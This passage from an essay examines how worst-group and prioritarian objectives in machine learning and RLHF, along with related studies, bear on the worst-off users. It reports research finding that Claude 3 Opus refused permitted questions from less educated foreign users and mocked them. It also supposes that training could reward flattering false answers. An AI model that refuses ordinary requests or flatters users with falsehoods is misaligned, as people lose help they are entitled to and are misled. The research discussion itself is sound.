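Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and L_g(θ) is its average loss on group g, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. The formula says to find the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible. We get the same answer by imagining an opponent who puts weights q on the groups, adding up to 1, to make the weighted loss as high as possible:

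min over θ of max over q of q₁L₁(θ) + q₂L₂(θ) + … + q_mL_m(θ)

The opponent's best reply is always to put all the weight on the worst group. Jumping straight to that reply makes training unstable, so the algorithm moves the weights gradually:

1. Measure the loss for each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
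3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss.
4. Repeat.

(To save computing time, the published version draws examples from one group at a time and updates that group's weight.)

In a small example, the whole model is a single number, θ. The right answer is 0 for group A (90% of the population) and 1 for group B (the other 10%), and the loss is the squared distance from the right answer. Standard training settles at θ = 0.1, where A's loss is 0.01 and B's is 0.81. The worst-group algorithm then starts from θ = 0.1 with equal weights on the two groups, using a step size of 1 for the weights and 0.1 for the model.

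| Round | θ at the start | Loss (A, B) | New weights (A, B) | θ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01, 0.81 | 0.31, 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.05, 0.61 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.11, 0.44 | 0.15, 0.85 | 0.44 |

In the first round, B's loss multiplies its weight by e^0.81, or about 2.25, and A's weight hardly changes before rescaling. Raising θ now lowers the weighted loss, so the update moves θ from 0.10 to 0.22. B's weight keeps growing as long as B has the higher loss. In the fourth round, θ overshoots 0.5, so A has the higher loss and weight starts to shift back to A.

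The worst-off group's loss is lowest at θ = 0.5, where both groups have a loss of 0.25. The average loss is therefore also 0.25, compared with 0.09 under standard training. The model can swing back and forth around the best point, so the convergence proof by Sagawa and colleagues applies to the average of the models from all the rounds. The proof requires the loss to be convex (bowl-shaped), which isn't true for neural networks.

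In this example, training would also settle at 0.5 with a much simpler method, which gives each group a fixed weight of one half. The more elaborate algorithm has an advantage when groups differ in how hard they are to learn as well as in size.

### Early results and the problem of new data

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, most of which showed the bird against its usual background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. The second task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were the smallest group. In the third, a language model had to judge how two sentences were related, and the groups depended on whether a sentence contained a word such as "never".

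Their first attempts mostly failed. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, which brings the training loss close to zero for every group and leaves almost nothing to improve for the worst one. On the celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy was nearly 100% in training but 41.1% on new images, the same as with standard training.

The method worked once the researchers stopped the networks from memorising the data by penalising large values of θ or ending training early. In the most thorough comparison, they separately tuned standard training, simple upweighting (which draws examples from every group equally often) and the worst-group objective. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new data for the worst group, with the overall average in brackets.

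| Task | Standard training | Simple upweighting | Worst-group objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7 (97.0) | 88.0 (95.1) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| Hair colour | 47.8 (94.9) | 83.3 (92.9) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4 (82.8) | 64.8 (81.2) | 77.7 (81.4) |

Compared with standard training, the worst group's accuracy rose by between 11 and 41 percentage points, and average accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. But simple upweighting achieved most of the gain on the two image tasks. The more complicated method was clearly better only on the sentence task. Upweighting made the model fit the rarest group in that task extremely closely, at the expense of the others, and the worst group did slightly worse than with standard training.

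Accuracy is also hard to measure for small groups. If a model gets 90% of 56 examples right, the standard error of that figure is about 4 percentage points, so chance can easily decide which group looks worst. Training accuracy also tends to overstate how well a model will do on new images from small groups. In one of the bird models, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and new images for the smallest group, and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues partly corrected for this by adding a margin to each group's loss, with larger margins for smaller groups. That raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. When they made the margin too large, small groups did better at the expense of large ones.

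### From maximin to leximin

Like maximin, a worst-group objective takes only the worst off into account. Suppose three groups have losses of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under one model and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under another. The objective treats these models as equally good. It also gives no credit for lowering the second and third groups' losses, even when this can be done without making any group worse off. A criterion called minimax Pareto fairness rules out such waste by accepting only models that cannot be improved for one group without becoming worse for another.

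*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) applies the full leximin rule. Its procedure first finds the lowest achievable value for the highest group loss and sets that value as a ceiling. Among the models that do not exceed it, the procedure then looks for the one with the lowest second-highest group loss. That loss becomes a second ceiling, and so on. In the example above, this would select the model with losses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, because its second-highest loss is 0.3 instead of 0.4. Unlike some other fairness rules for machine learning, the procedure does not require groups to have equal losses.

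Leximin's lack of continuity is a practical problem because developers can only estimate losses from a sample. Suppose the lowest possible ceiling on any group's loss is 0.300, and under that ceiling the second group's loss can get no lower than 0.29. If a ceiling of 0.301 would let the second group's loss fall to 0.10, an estimation error of 0.001 can lead the procedure to select a completely different model. Diana and colleagues therefore define a stable, approximate version of leximin. They prove that this version carries over from the training sample to the wider population with high probability, and that their algorithms are efficient for simple models with convex losses. A network large enough to memorise its training data would still pass every stage at once, because all of its training losses would be near zero.

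### Language models and several reward models

MaxMin-RLHF applies the worst-group objective to language models. It trains a separate reward model for each group. It assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, refits the reward models, and repeats until the assignments stop changing, so it doesn't need group labels. It then trains the language model in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest expected reward and updating the language model to raise that group's reward.

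Chakraborty and colleagues ran a small test with film reviews and GPT-2, an early language model. They simulated a majority of 80% that liked positive reviews and a minority of 20% that liked short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. The two groups wanted compatible things, so the majority gave up little. No answer could satisfy both of the two types who disagree about every answer.

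The larger test used a model with 7 billion parameters, Tulu2-7B, and three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 supplied the preferences and judged the results. The table shows the percentage of each trained model's answers that beat the original model's, for the first and second group of each pair. For the pooled models, the ratio is the size of the first group relative to the second.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
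|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5, 60.0 | 56.0, 52.0 | 55.1, 45.1 |
| Second | 54.5, 56.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 54.0, 46.0 |
| Third | 57.8, 55.6 | 55.9, 52.6 | 56.0, 45.0 |

With MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's win rate is 10 to 15 points higher than with the 10:1 models, and the majority's is no lower. That comparison probably overstates the benefit, because MaxMin-RLHF seems to have been trained on groups of equal size. Compared with the pooled models that were also trained on equal groups, the second group gains 8, 2 and 3 points. The evaluation used only 50 questions, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The results all favor MaxMin-RLHF, but they are weak evidence of how large the benefit would be for real people.

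*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. It adjusts the group weights much as the algorithm for images does. The model's input also includes which group a question comes from, so the model can give different groups different answers. This makes conflicts between groups less severe than in MaxMin-RLHF, where one policy has to serve everyone.

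The experiment used real survey data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan to train Gemma-2B, a small language model. For each question, the model was trained to prefer a country's most popular answer to another answer chosen at random. On average over five runs, the method lowered the worst-served country's loss, raised its accuracy and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served countries. Training shifted weight from the first, third and fourth groups to the second and fifth, which had performed worse from the start. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, those two were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so giving more weight to countries with less data would have made its results worse.

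In simulations, Ramesh and colleagues also compared their method with weighting by group size. Weighting by size did nearly as well when the groups differed only in size, but it made no difference when they were equally large and one was harder to learn. Their method had its clearest advantage when the groups differed in both size and difficulty. They acknowledge that it offers little benefit when groups are similar in both respects, and that it may lower average performance. They suggest a setting that balances the worst group's result against the average, but leave open how to choose it.

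### Three ways to combine the groups' rewards

Zhong and colleagues make that choice explicit. They estimate a reward function for each party (a person or a group) and combine the parties' values with a formula from the same family as the prioritarian functions. The utilitarian version maximises the average and corresponds to γ = 0. The Nash version, named after the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of the values and corresponds to γ = 1. The egalitarian version maximises the lowest value. Their method also allows for error by judging each policy on the least favourable rewards consistent with the data.

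The same proven bound on the loss from limited data applies to all three versions, so by that measure favouring the worst off doesn't make the learning problem harder. The main test simulated 24 parties in three clusters with different preferences, and half of the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the rest. A policy trained for the Nash objective did better than one trained on pooled data on the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian measures. Giving every party equal weight in the pooled reward model didn't close the gap, because a single set of scores couldn't represent three conflicting sets of preferences. The test didn't involve a language model, and the theory assumes that developers know which party each person belongs to and that people report their preferences honestly.

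The Nash version also depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. Developers can learn from comparisons only how much better one answer is than another, so they have to add a constant to make all the values positive. Suppose one policy gives two parties 1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.3. The second has the higher product, 0.15 against 0.10. If we add 1 to every value, the products become 2.2 for the first policy and 1.95 for the second, so the first wins even though the preferences haven't changed. Prioritarians face the same difficulty in deciding what counts as zero well-being, except that in machine learning the zero point may be only a technical convenience.

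The result also depends on whether the formula counts parties or people. Zhong and colleagues give each party equal weight. If 99% of people always disagree with the other 1% and each group is treated as one party, the Nash objective gives each group its preferred answer half the time. If every person counts separately, γ = 1 gives the smaller group its preferred answer only 1% of the time. Maximin gives each group 50% either way because it ignores group size.

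### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has concentrated on making these methods practical. *MPO* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF takes a lot of computation because it needs several reward models, and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable. This instability probably arises in part because MaxMin-RLHF updates the model for only the worst-off group in each round. Sagawa and colleagues had replaced a similar rule with gradual changes in the group weights to avoid this instability. *MPO* avoids joint training by combining language models that developers have already trained for different preferences.

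The reference model can disadvantage a minority even when the reward is right. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this model tends to fit the majority's behaviour, and that the penalty for departing from it passes the bias on to the trained model. Under the standard formula, a reward strong enough to raise an answer's frequency from 50% to 90% would raise an answer that starts at 1% to only about 8%. To correct this, the paper uses separate reference models for majority and minority users.

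*MixDPO* (2026) is an attempt to help minorities without a worst-group objective. Standard methods treat every comparison as equally important, so common but weak preferences can outweigh rare but strong ones, and an improvement in the average can hide a decline for a smaller group. *MixDPO* models preference strength as varying across comparisons. This is closer to a more accurate utilitarianism than to priority for the worst off, but a minority with strong preferences would benefit.

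A common training method scores each answer relative to others that the model has just produced, which favours the dominant preferences. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each answer's reward with past rewards for the same preference group. In the paper's tests, this led to higher rewards and faster learning than the usual method. Like upweighting, it is a simple correction, and developers should probably try something of this kind before a full worst-group objective.

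*Which Preferences to Train On?* takes a middle course between the average and the worst case. It has an adversary choose the mix of preferences to train on, but limits how much weight the adversary can put on any single one. As the limit is relaxed, the objective approaches maximin, much as a prioritarian function does when γ grows. *MINT* (2026) is stricter and ranks candidate answers by their lowest score on any of several objectives. If the objectives were helpfulness and safety, an answer scoring 4 on both would beat one scoring 9 and 1. The paper presents this as a remedy for models that neglect one of their objectives, and explicitly not as a universal improvement.

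Most of these methods need a list of groups, and people belong to more than one. Ten overlapping categories can produce up to 1,024 combinations, many of which would contain too little data to learn from. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) seeks a way to give every listed group a guarantee at once, with a penalty that rises only modestly as the number of groups increases. When an algorithm infers the groups from people's choices, as in MaxMin-RLHF, the groups may also reflect chance patterns in the sample. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore calls for evidence that inferred groups are stable, and for tests on questions and groups held out of training. It adds that no training method can correct for unrepresentative feedback, which matters most for people missing from the data.

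### Groups and losses, persons and lives

The worst-off group in these systems may not be badly off in any sense that concerns a prioritarian. In the hair-colour task, the group was blond men in photographs of celebrities, who counted as worst off because a network misjudged their hair colour. A rich user with unusual tastes can have a higher loss than a severely disabled user whose choices are easy to predict. Moral leximin compares whole lives, but a training loss covers only one kind of prediction, and lowering it improves someone's life only if the system's answers matter to them.

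Some groups' losses can't be reduced very far. Suppose the members of one group choose consistently, while those of another choose the same answer only 60% of the time when asked the same question again. On the usual measure, no model can get the second group's loss below about 0.67, and a model that guessed at random would score 0.69. The algorithm would keep adding weight to this group and taking it from groups that could still benefit. People with cognitive impairments may answer less consistently, in which case they would have the most weight in training and might get nothing from it. Measuring how far each group's loss is above the lowest achievable level would avoid the problem, but developers rarely know that level.

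Reward models have a related weakness. The comparisons they learn from show which answers a group prefers, but can't alone establish that one group is worse off than another. MaxMin-RLHF compares the groups' expected rewards anyway, so its choice of the worst-off group depends partly on where each reward model's zero point happens to fall.

Averaging within groups can hide the worst-off individuals. Suppose everyone in one group has a loss of 0.35, while half of another group has a loss of 0.1 and the other half 0.5. The second group's average is 0.3, so a worst-group objective gives priority to the first, although the people with the highest losses are all in the second. In the survey experiment, the target was each country's most popular answer, so a Nigerian who disagreed with that answer counted as well served whenever the model gave it. Smaller groups would reduce this problem but leave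 less data for estimating each group's loss. If every person were a separate group, the objective would be much closer to the moral form of maximin, but most of the estimates would be too noisy to show who was worst off.

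## Whom do AI systems serve worst, and do these objectives reach them?

Language models sometimes give worse answers to people who seem less educated or less fluent in English. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this by adding a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. One biography was of Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'". Another was of Alexei, from a Russian village, who wrote in broken English. Others described people with doctorates. The test gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA.

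On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described a less educated user than when there was no biography. Accuracy fell most when the user was also not a native speaker. A further test used pairs of biographies that differed only in education. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
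|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Claude's accuracy in science was 26 points lower with the biography of the Iranian with little education than with no biography, but only 1 point lower with the highly educated Iranian's. GPT-4 had no significant gaps in this comparison. Llama 3 did much worse in science with every biography, including the highly educated American's, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of education.

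Some of Claude's gap came from refusals. It declined 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6% of those without a user biography. It wouldn't tell one such foreign user when ovulation usually occurs and suggested talking about his interests instead, though it answered correctly for other users. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues examined Claude's refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of its responses to less educated users and under 1% of those to highly educated users.

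The biographies were caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, so the study probably exaggerates the gaps. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of indicating a user's age, gender or race, and found more bias when identity was stated outright than when models had to infer it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) shows that the cue can even reverse the result. Two models refused more requests when users said they were Black, but almost none when the request was in African American dialect.

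*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) found similar instability in a larger test that included GPT-5.2. Changing the type of cue altered the models' advice more than changing the race it indicated. None of these three studies was about education, but they are a reason not to treat the gap found with one set of biographies as a measure of how real people fare.

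Giving a model an explicit biography of the user is also becoming more realistic, because many chatbots now store facts about their users and reuse them in later conversations. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that, with such stored facts, models scored better on tests of emotional reasoning when the user was privileged, even though the right answers didn't depend on the user.

### Newer models

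Newer models still vary with the user's stated education, though by less than Claude 3 Opus did. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, tested three models with 18 user identities. Of the six attributes tested, education affected factual accuracy the most. In Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy on TruthfulQA differed by up to 3.8 points between identities. They also trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the model's internal activity, and it was right 86% to 87% of the time for every identity. The model apparently had the same information for everyone but used it unequally. Removing irrelevant identity statements from the questions reduced the differences by 77% on average.

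Other studies leave identity out and change only the wording, which is closer to ordinary use. *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to rewrite medical exam questions as people with different levels of literacy might ask them. GPT-5.4-mini answered 82.4% correctly in the low-literacy wording and 83.4% when the original question came with expert instructions on how to reason, which was the only significant difference between any two versions.

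Measuring accuracy may miss most of the problem, however. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned 60 low-risk health questions into 4,320 prompts in English and Chinese, varying their formality and apparent health literacy. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models answered every question, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But answers to the low-literacy versions left out more key information and gave fewer concrete next steps. Similarly, in *DischargeSim* (2025), simulated hospital patients with high health literacy generally got clearer and more empathetic responses, while factual accuracy stayed about the same.

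A shorter answer may suit someone who finds reading difficult. Xu and colleagues tried to allow for this by marking answers down only for missing content, such as warning signs, not for plain language. Even a readable answer leaves a person worse off if it doesn't say when to see a doctor.

The quality of a request also affects how well models do on writing tasks. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested 34 open-weight models on requests translated from Chinese into English at different levels of fluency. A one-point improvement in one aspect of a request, on a four-point scale, went with an answer rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Answers from a model ten times larger were rated about 0.21 points higher. At 0.14 points per level, going from the best to the worst level on one aspect would lower the rating about as much as using a model a hundred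 times smaller. Part of this difference isn't unequal treatment, because requests at the lowest level for content were vague or off-topic, and no model could fully make up for that.

Education and fluency are poor proxies for intellectual disability, and direct tests with users who have intellectual disabilities seem to be rare. Disability benchmarks tend to measure how models handle disability as a topic. *AccessEval* (2025) scores answers to disability-related questions for nine types of disability, and *Who Gets Left Behind?* (2025) examines how fully answers address each type, including developmental and learning disorders. An answer can cover a disability well and still be useless to someone who has it. The results on low-literacy wording make it plausible that people with intellectual disabilities also get incomplete answers, but the size of the gap is not yet known.

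### Why a worst-group objective can miss them

A worst-group objective usually compares only the groups that developers have defined. Few people tell a chatbot that they have an intellectual disability, and many would have good reason not to want a company to record it. Their losses are then hidden in the average for some larger group.

Suppose a company trains a tax assistant and can adjust only the amount of detail in its answers, θ. The company has labels for two groups, employees and the self-employed. The self-employed are 10% of users and need full detail, θ = 1. Most employees are best served by θ = 0.4. But 4% of all users are employees with intellectual disabilities who need very short answers, θ = 0, and the company doesn't know who they are. Each person's loss is the squared distance between θ and what they need.

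| Group | Standard training (θ = 0.44) | Worst of two labelled groups (θ = 0.69) | Worst of three labelled groups (θ = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Employees, as the company measures them | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Most employees | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Employees with intellectual disabilities | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The worst-group objective cuts the highest group loss the company measures from 0.31 to 0.10, but it more than doubles the loss for employees with intellectual disabilities, who end up worse off than anyone was under standard training. The company can't see this because they make up less than a twentieth of the employees it averages over. If it could label them as a third group, the objective would give θ = 0.50 and nobody's loss would be above 0.25.

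Labels aren't enough if a group provides no data. Someone who can't work out how to rate an answer, or who gives up after a bad one, provides no feedback to train on. *The AI Gap* (2025), a survey of people of different socioeconomic status, found that upper-class people used chatbots more often and that prompts differed in length and concreteness between classes. If the employees with intellectual disabilities in the example gave no feedback, the two-group objective would settle at θ = 0.70 and their loss would rise to 0.49.

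Even a group with a label and plenty of feedback can be served badly, because the training loss measures agreement with people's ratings, and people may rate highly an answer that doesn't help them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause of the gaps they found. Raters who know little about a subject probably prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so training on their ratings could reward a model for telling less educated users things that are false. A worst-group objective might make this worse. If a group approves of 90% of flattering but false answers and 70% of accurate ones, giving it more false answers raises its reward. Omissions cause a similar problem, since a patient who has never heard of a warning sign won't mark an answer down for leaving it out.

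For questions with known right answers, developers can avoid much of this. They could write each question at several levels of literacy, treat each level as a group, and score the answers against a checklist prepared by experts. They wouldn't need to know who is disabled or rely on anyone's ratings. Often the groups' interests don't conflict either, because giving a complete answer to a simply worded health question takes nothing from people who word it well. A utilitarian would want to fix that gap too. Xu and colleagues instructed models to keep the medical content the same however a question was worded, which reduced the loss of information in most of them, by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen.

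### Choosing whose feedback to collect

When ratings are expensive, developers often let a language model predict what people would prefer and ask real people about only some of the comparisons. The predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a way of deciding whom to ask, called welfare-aware preference acquisition:

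1. A base model predicts which of two answers each person would prefer, for every comparison.
2. Several other models make their own predictions, and the method uses their average to estimate how wrong the base model is about each one.
3. Each person gets a score for how accurately the predictions represent them overall.
4. The method picks the question whose answer would add most to social welfare, updates that person's score, and repeats until the budget runs out.

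Developers then train a language model on the answers they have collected, plus the base model's predictions for everything else.

Social welfare here is a prioritarian function of the scores, so the worst off are the people the predictions represent least accurately. Developers can also give extra weight to a target group of their choice. This is effectively a status weight, s, because it applies regardless of how well the predictions already represent the group. The weight could favour disabled users or the company's best customers. Ding and colleagues prove that picking one question at a time gives the highest possible welfare for a given budget, if the estimates are taken as correct.

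They tested the method on simulated people, each with a written profile and synthetic preferences, and revealed the stored preference for each question the method selected. When limited to 20% of the comparisons, the method clearly beat choosing at random. In the collection of African profiles, the average score rose from 81.9 to 90.4 out of 100 with the method and to 85.5 with random questions. For the worst-represented tenth, it rose from 77.1 to 87.5 with the method and to 81.8 with random questions.

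Those figures come from the version with no priority for the worst off, which maximises the average score. Adding strong priority, equivalent to γ = 6, raised the score of the worst-represented tenth by only another 0.08 to 0.29 points across the four main collections. The gain is small largely because Ding and colleagues add 0.5 to every score (measured from 0 to 1) before applying the formula, and the scores are close together to begin with. A high value of γ can therefore mean very little priority in practice. Even at γ = 6, an improvement for someone at the African profiles' bottom-tenth average counts only about 25% more than the same improvement for someone at the overall average.

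The status weight had a much larger effect. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people, with no priority for the worst off, sent them more than a third of the questions. Their scores rose by 9 to 10 points, while the average score and the scores of the worst-represented tenth fell. Adding strong priority for the worst off recovered some of those losses.

Most of these differences disappeared once Ding and colleagues trained language models on the data. Across four combinations of priority and status weight in two collections, each measure changed by at most 0.13 points for people whose data was in the training set. Choosing questions by this method instead of at random improved results by at least 0.37 points. With both kinds of priority combined, asking 20% of the questions achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from having every real answer. There is good evidence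 that the method finds useful questions, but much weaker evidence that priority for the worst off changes what people get from the trained model.

The method also depends on the other models not making the same mistakes as the base model. Suppose the base model puts the chance that a woman prefers the first answer at 90%, but she always prefers the second. The actual squared error is 0.81. If the other models put the chance at 20%, the method estimates an error of 0.65 and will probably query her. If they also put it at 90%, the method estimates an error of only 0.09 and treats the prediction as accurate. Language models learn from similar data, so they may well share mistakes about people who rarely appear in it, including people with severe cognitive impairments. The method can't help people outside its pool of profiles. Its scores also measure how well it predicts preferences, so the earlier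 gap between preference and benefit remains.

### Models that allocate resources

A language model could also affect people by deciding who gets what. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a model hands out tasks one at a time to 12 recipients, which are smaller language models of varying ability. Tasks stand for opportunities to work, and a recipient's welfare is the number of tasks it has received. The allocator starts with a rating of each recipient's general ability and then gets feedback on the group's results and on inequality. Giving tasks to the strongest recipients produces more correct answers for the cost but is less equal than spreading the tasks around.

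The table shows results for three of the 20 models and three simple rules, over 63 simulations. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so a score of 1 means every recipient got the same number of tasks. The combined score is equality multiplied by return on cost.

| Allocator | Equality | Return on cost | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: fewest tasks so far | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
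| Rule: highest returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Rule: random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Every model distributed tasks less equally than random assignment would, and Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian preference. That description doesn't quite fit, because if welfare is the number of tasks received, total welfare is the same whoever gets a task, and a utilitarian would have no reason to favour more able recipients. The models favoured output and gave recipients fewer tasks the less able they were, or seemed to be, which is close to the simplest form of capability-ranked concern.

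The models weren't very good at maximising output either. None achieved much more than half the return of the simple rule that favoured high performers, and only five of the 20 had a better combined score than random assignment. This is partly because some of the models that rank highest for general conversation, such as GPT-5, relied too much on the initial ratings and too little on how recipients performed. In a hiring system, the equivalent would be trusting a candidate's credentials over their work.

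When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. They also tried four kinds of persuasion on ten models. Promising rewards for equal distributions or threatening penalties for unequal ones raised equality by 0.08 on average but reduced returns. Appeals to social norms or to fairness as a value raised it by only 0.03 and 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 responded most strongly to threats, with a rise of 0.23. If a sentence or two of instructions can change a model's behavior this much, who writes them matters more than the model's default leaning.

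The simulation is weaker evidence of how models would treat people, because its recipients have no well-being and a model might reasonably give more weight to equality between human workers than between pieces of software. The models also date from 2025.

### What people choose for an AI

Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*, gave people a similar choice. In one version, participants played a game in which each member of a group gathered wood from a separate field, some thick with trees and others sparse. They chose between two principles for an AI assistant, which could either concentrate on the dense fields, where its help produced the most wood, or help the players who were worst off. Having a sparse field is like having a low conversion rate in Sen's example.

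Some participants knew which field they would have, and others chose from behind a veil of ignorance. Across five studies with 2,508 people, those behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst off. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice, and were more likely to stand by it after learning their position. Participants' attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain these results. This gives some support to Rawls's view that the case for maximin as a standard of fairness doesn't depend on whether it is a good rule for gambles.

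These results are compatible with other experiments that seem to contradict them. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman asked people to imagine having an equal chance of being anyone affected by a decision. This made them more willing to accept, for example, sacrificing one person to save five. Leximin also favours saving the five. Someone dies either way, so the worst-off person is equally badly off in both outcomes, and the next worst off does better if fewer people die.

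A stronger reason for doubt is that Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles. In earlier experiments, which Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer describe in *Choosing Justice* (1992), groups behind a veil could choose among several principles for distributing income. Most chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and hardly any chose the difference principle. So people who favour the worst off over the total when those are the only options may actually want a decent minimum. The experiments also built in Rawls's assumption of full cooperation, because everyone in them could understand and play the game, and no one behind the veil had to consider that they might be too impaired to take part.

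Research on compromise suggests that people want a rule between maximising the total and maximising the minimum. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Jared Moore, Yejin Choi and Sydney Levine (2024) studied cases where groups of people value the options differently, and compared choosing the option with the highest sum of values with choosing the one with the highest product. If one option is worth 10 to one group and 1 to another, and a second is worth 5 to each, the first has the higher sum (11 against 10) but the second has the higher product (25 against 10). Participants strongly preferred the compromises with the highest product, and language models' judgements differed from theirs in important ways.

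Maximising the product corresponds to γ = 1, the level of priority at which Sen's disabled man gets an equal share of income. Maximin would also choose the second option in this example, so a preference for that option can't show whether people would give the worst off more priority than γ = 1 does. Testing that would require a choice such as 10 and 4, which has the higher product, against 5 and 5, which has the higher minimum.

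## Do these rules make people worse off for nobody's gain?

Choosing 5 and 5 over 10 and 4 leaves one person 5 units worse off and the other 1 unit better off. Critics also accuse people who favour the worse off of seeing something good in losses that help nobody. Parfit called this the levelling down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then it must be better in one way if everyone who is better off suffers some misfortune and becomes as badly off as everyone else, even though nobody gains. Parfit said that many people find this absurd. For example, an epidemic that left everyone unable to walk would end an inequality between wheelchair users and other people without helping any wheelchair users.

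The objection applies only to people who think inequality is bad in itself. Someone who opposes inequality for its effects, such as resentment or the political power it gives the rich, can say that levelling down is good only when it has good effects, in which case somebody gains.

Suppose a change takes two people's levels of well-being from (2, 9) to (2, 3). These levels already include any relief the worse-off person feels. The last two rows of the table are for egalitarians who subtract a penalty for the gap between the two people from their total well-being.

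| Rule | (2, 9) | (2, 3) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 11 | 5 | (2, 9) |
| Prioritarian, γ = 1 | 2.89 | 1.79 | (2, 9) |
| Leximin | 2, then 9 | 2, then 3 | (2, 9) |
| Maximin | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Total minus half the gap | 7.5 | 4.5 | (2, 9) |
| Total minus twice the gap | −3 | 3 | (2, 3) |

Every prioritarian function ranks (2, 9) above (2, 3), whatever the value of γ, because the person at 2 adds the same amount to both scores and the other person adds more at 9 than at 3. Leximin also ranks (2, 9) higher, because it breaks the tie by comparing the better-off person's levels. Plain maximin is indifferent between the two. It never requires levelling down, but it gives no reason against it, so a government that followed maximin could take 6 units from the better-off person for a reason as minor as simplifying a form. The simple version of the difference principle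 has the same defect.

Parfit distinguished strong egalitarians, who think levelling down sometimes makes an outcome better overall, from moderate ones, who think the loss of well-being always outweighs the gain in equality. In this example, an egalitarian is moderate if the penalty for each unit of the gap is less than 1.

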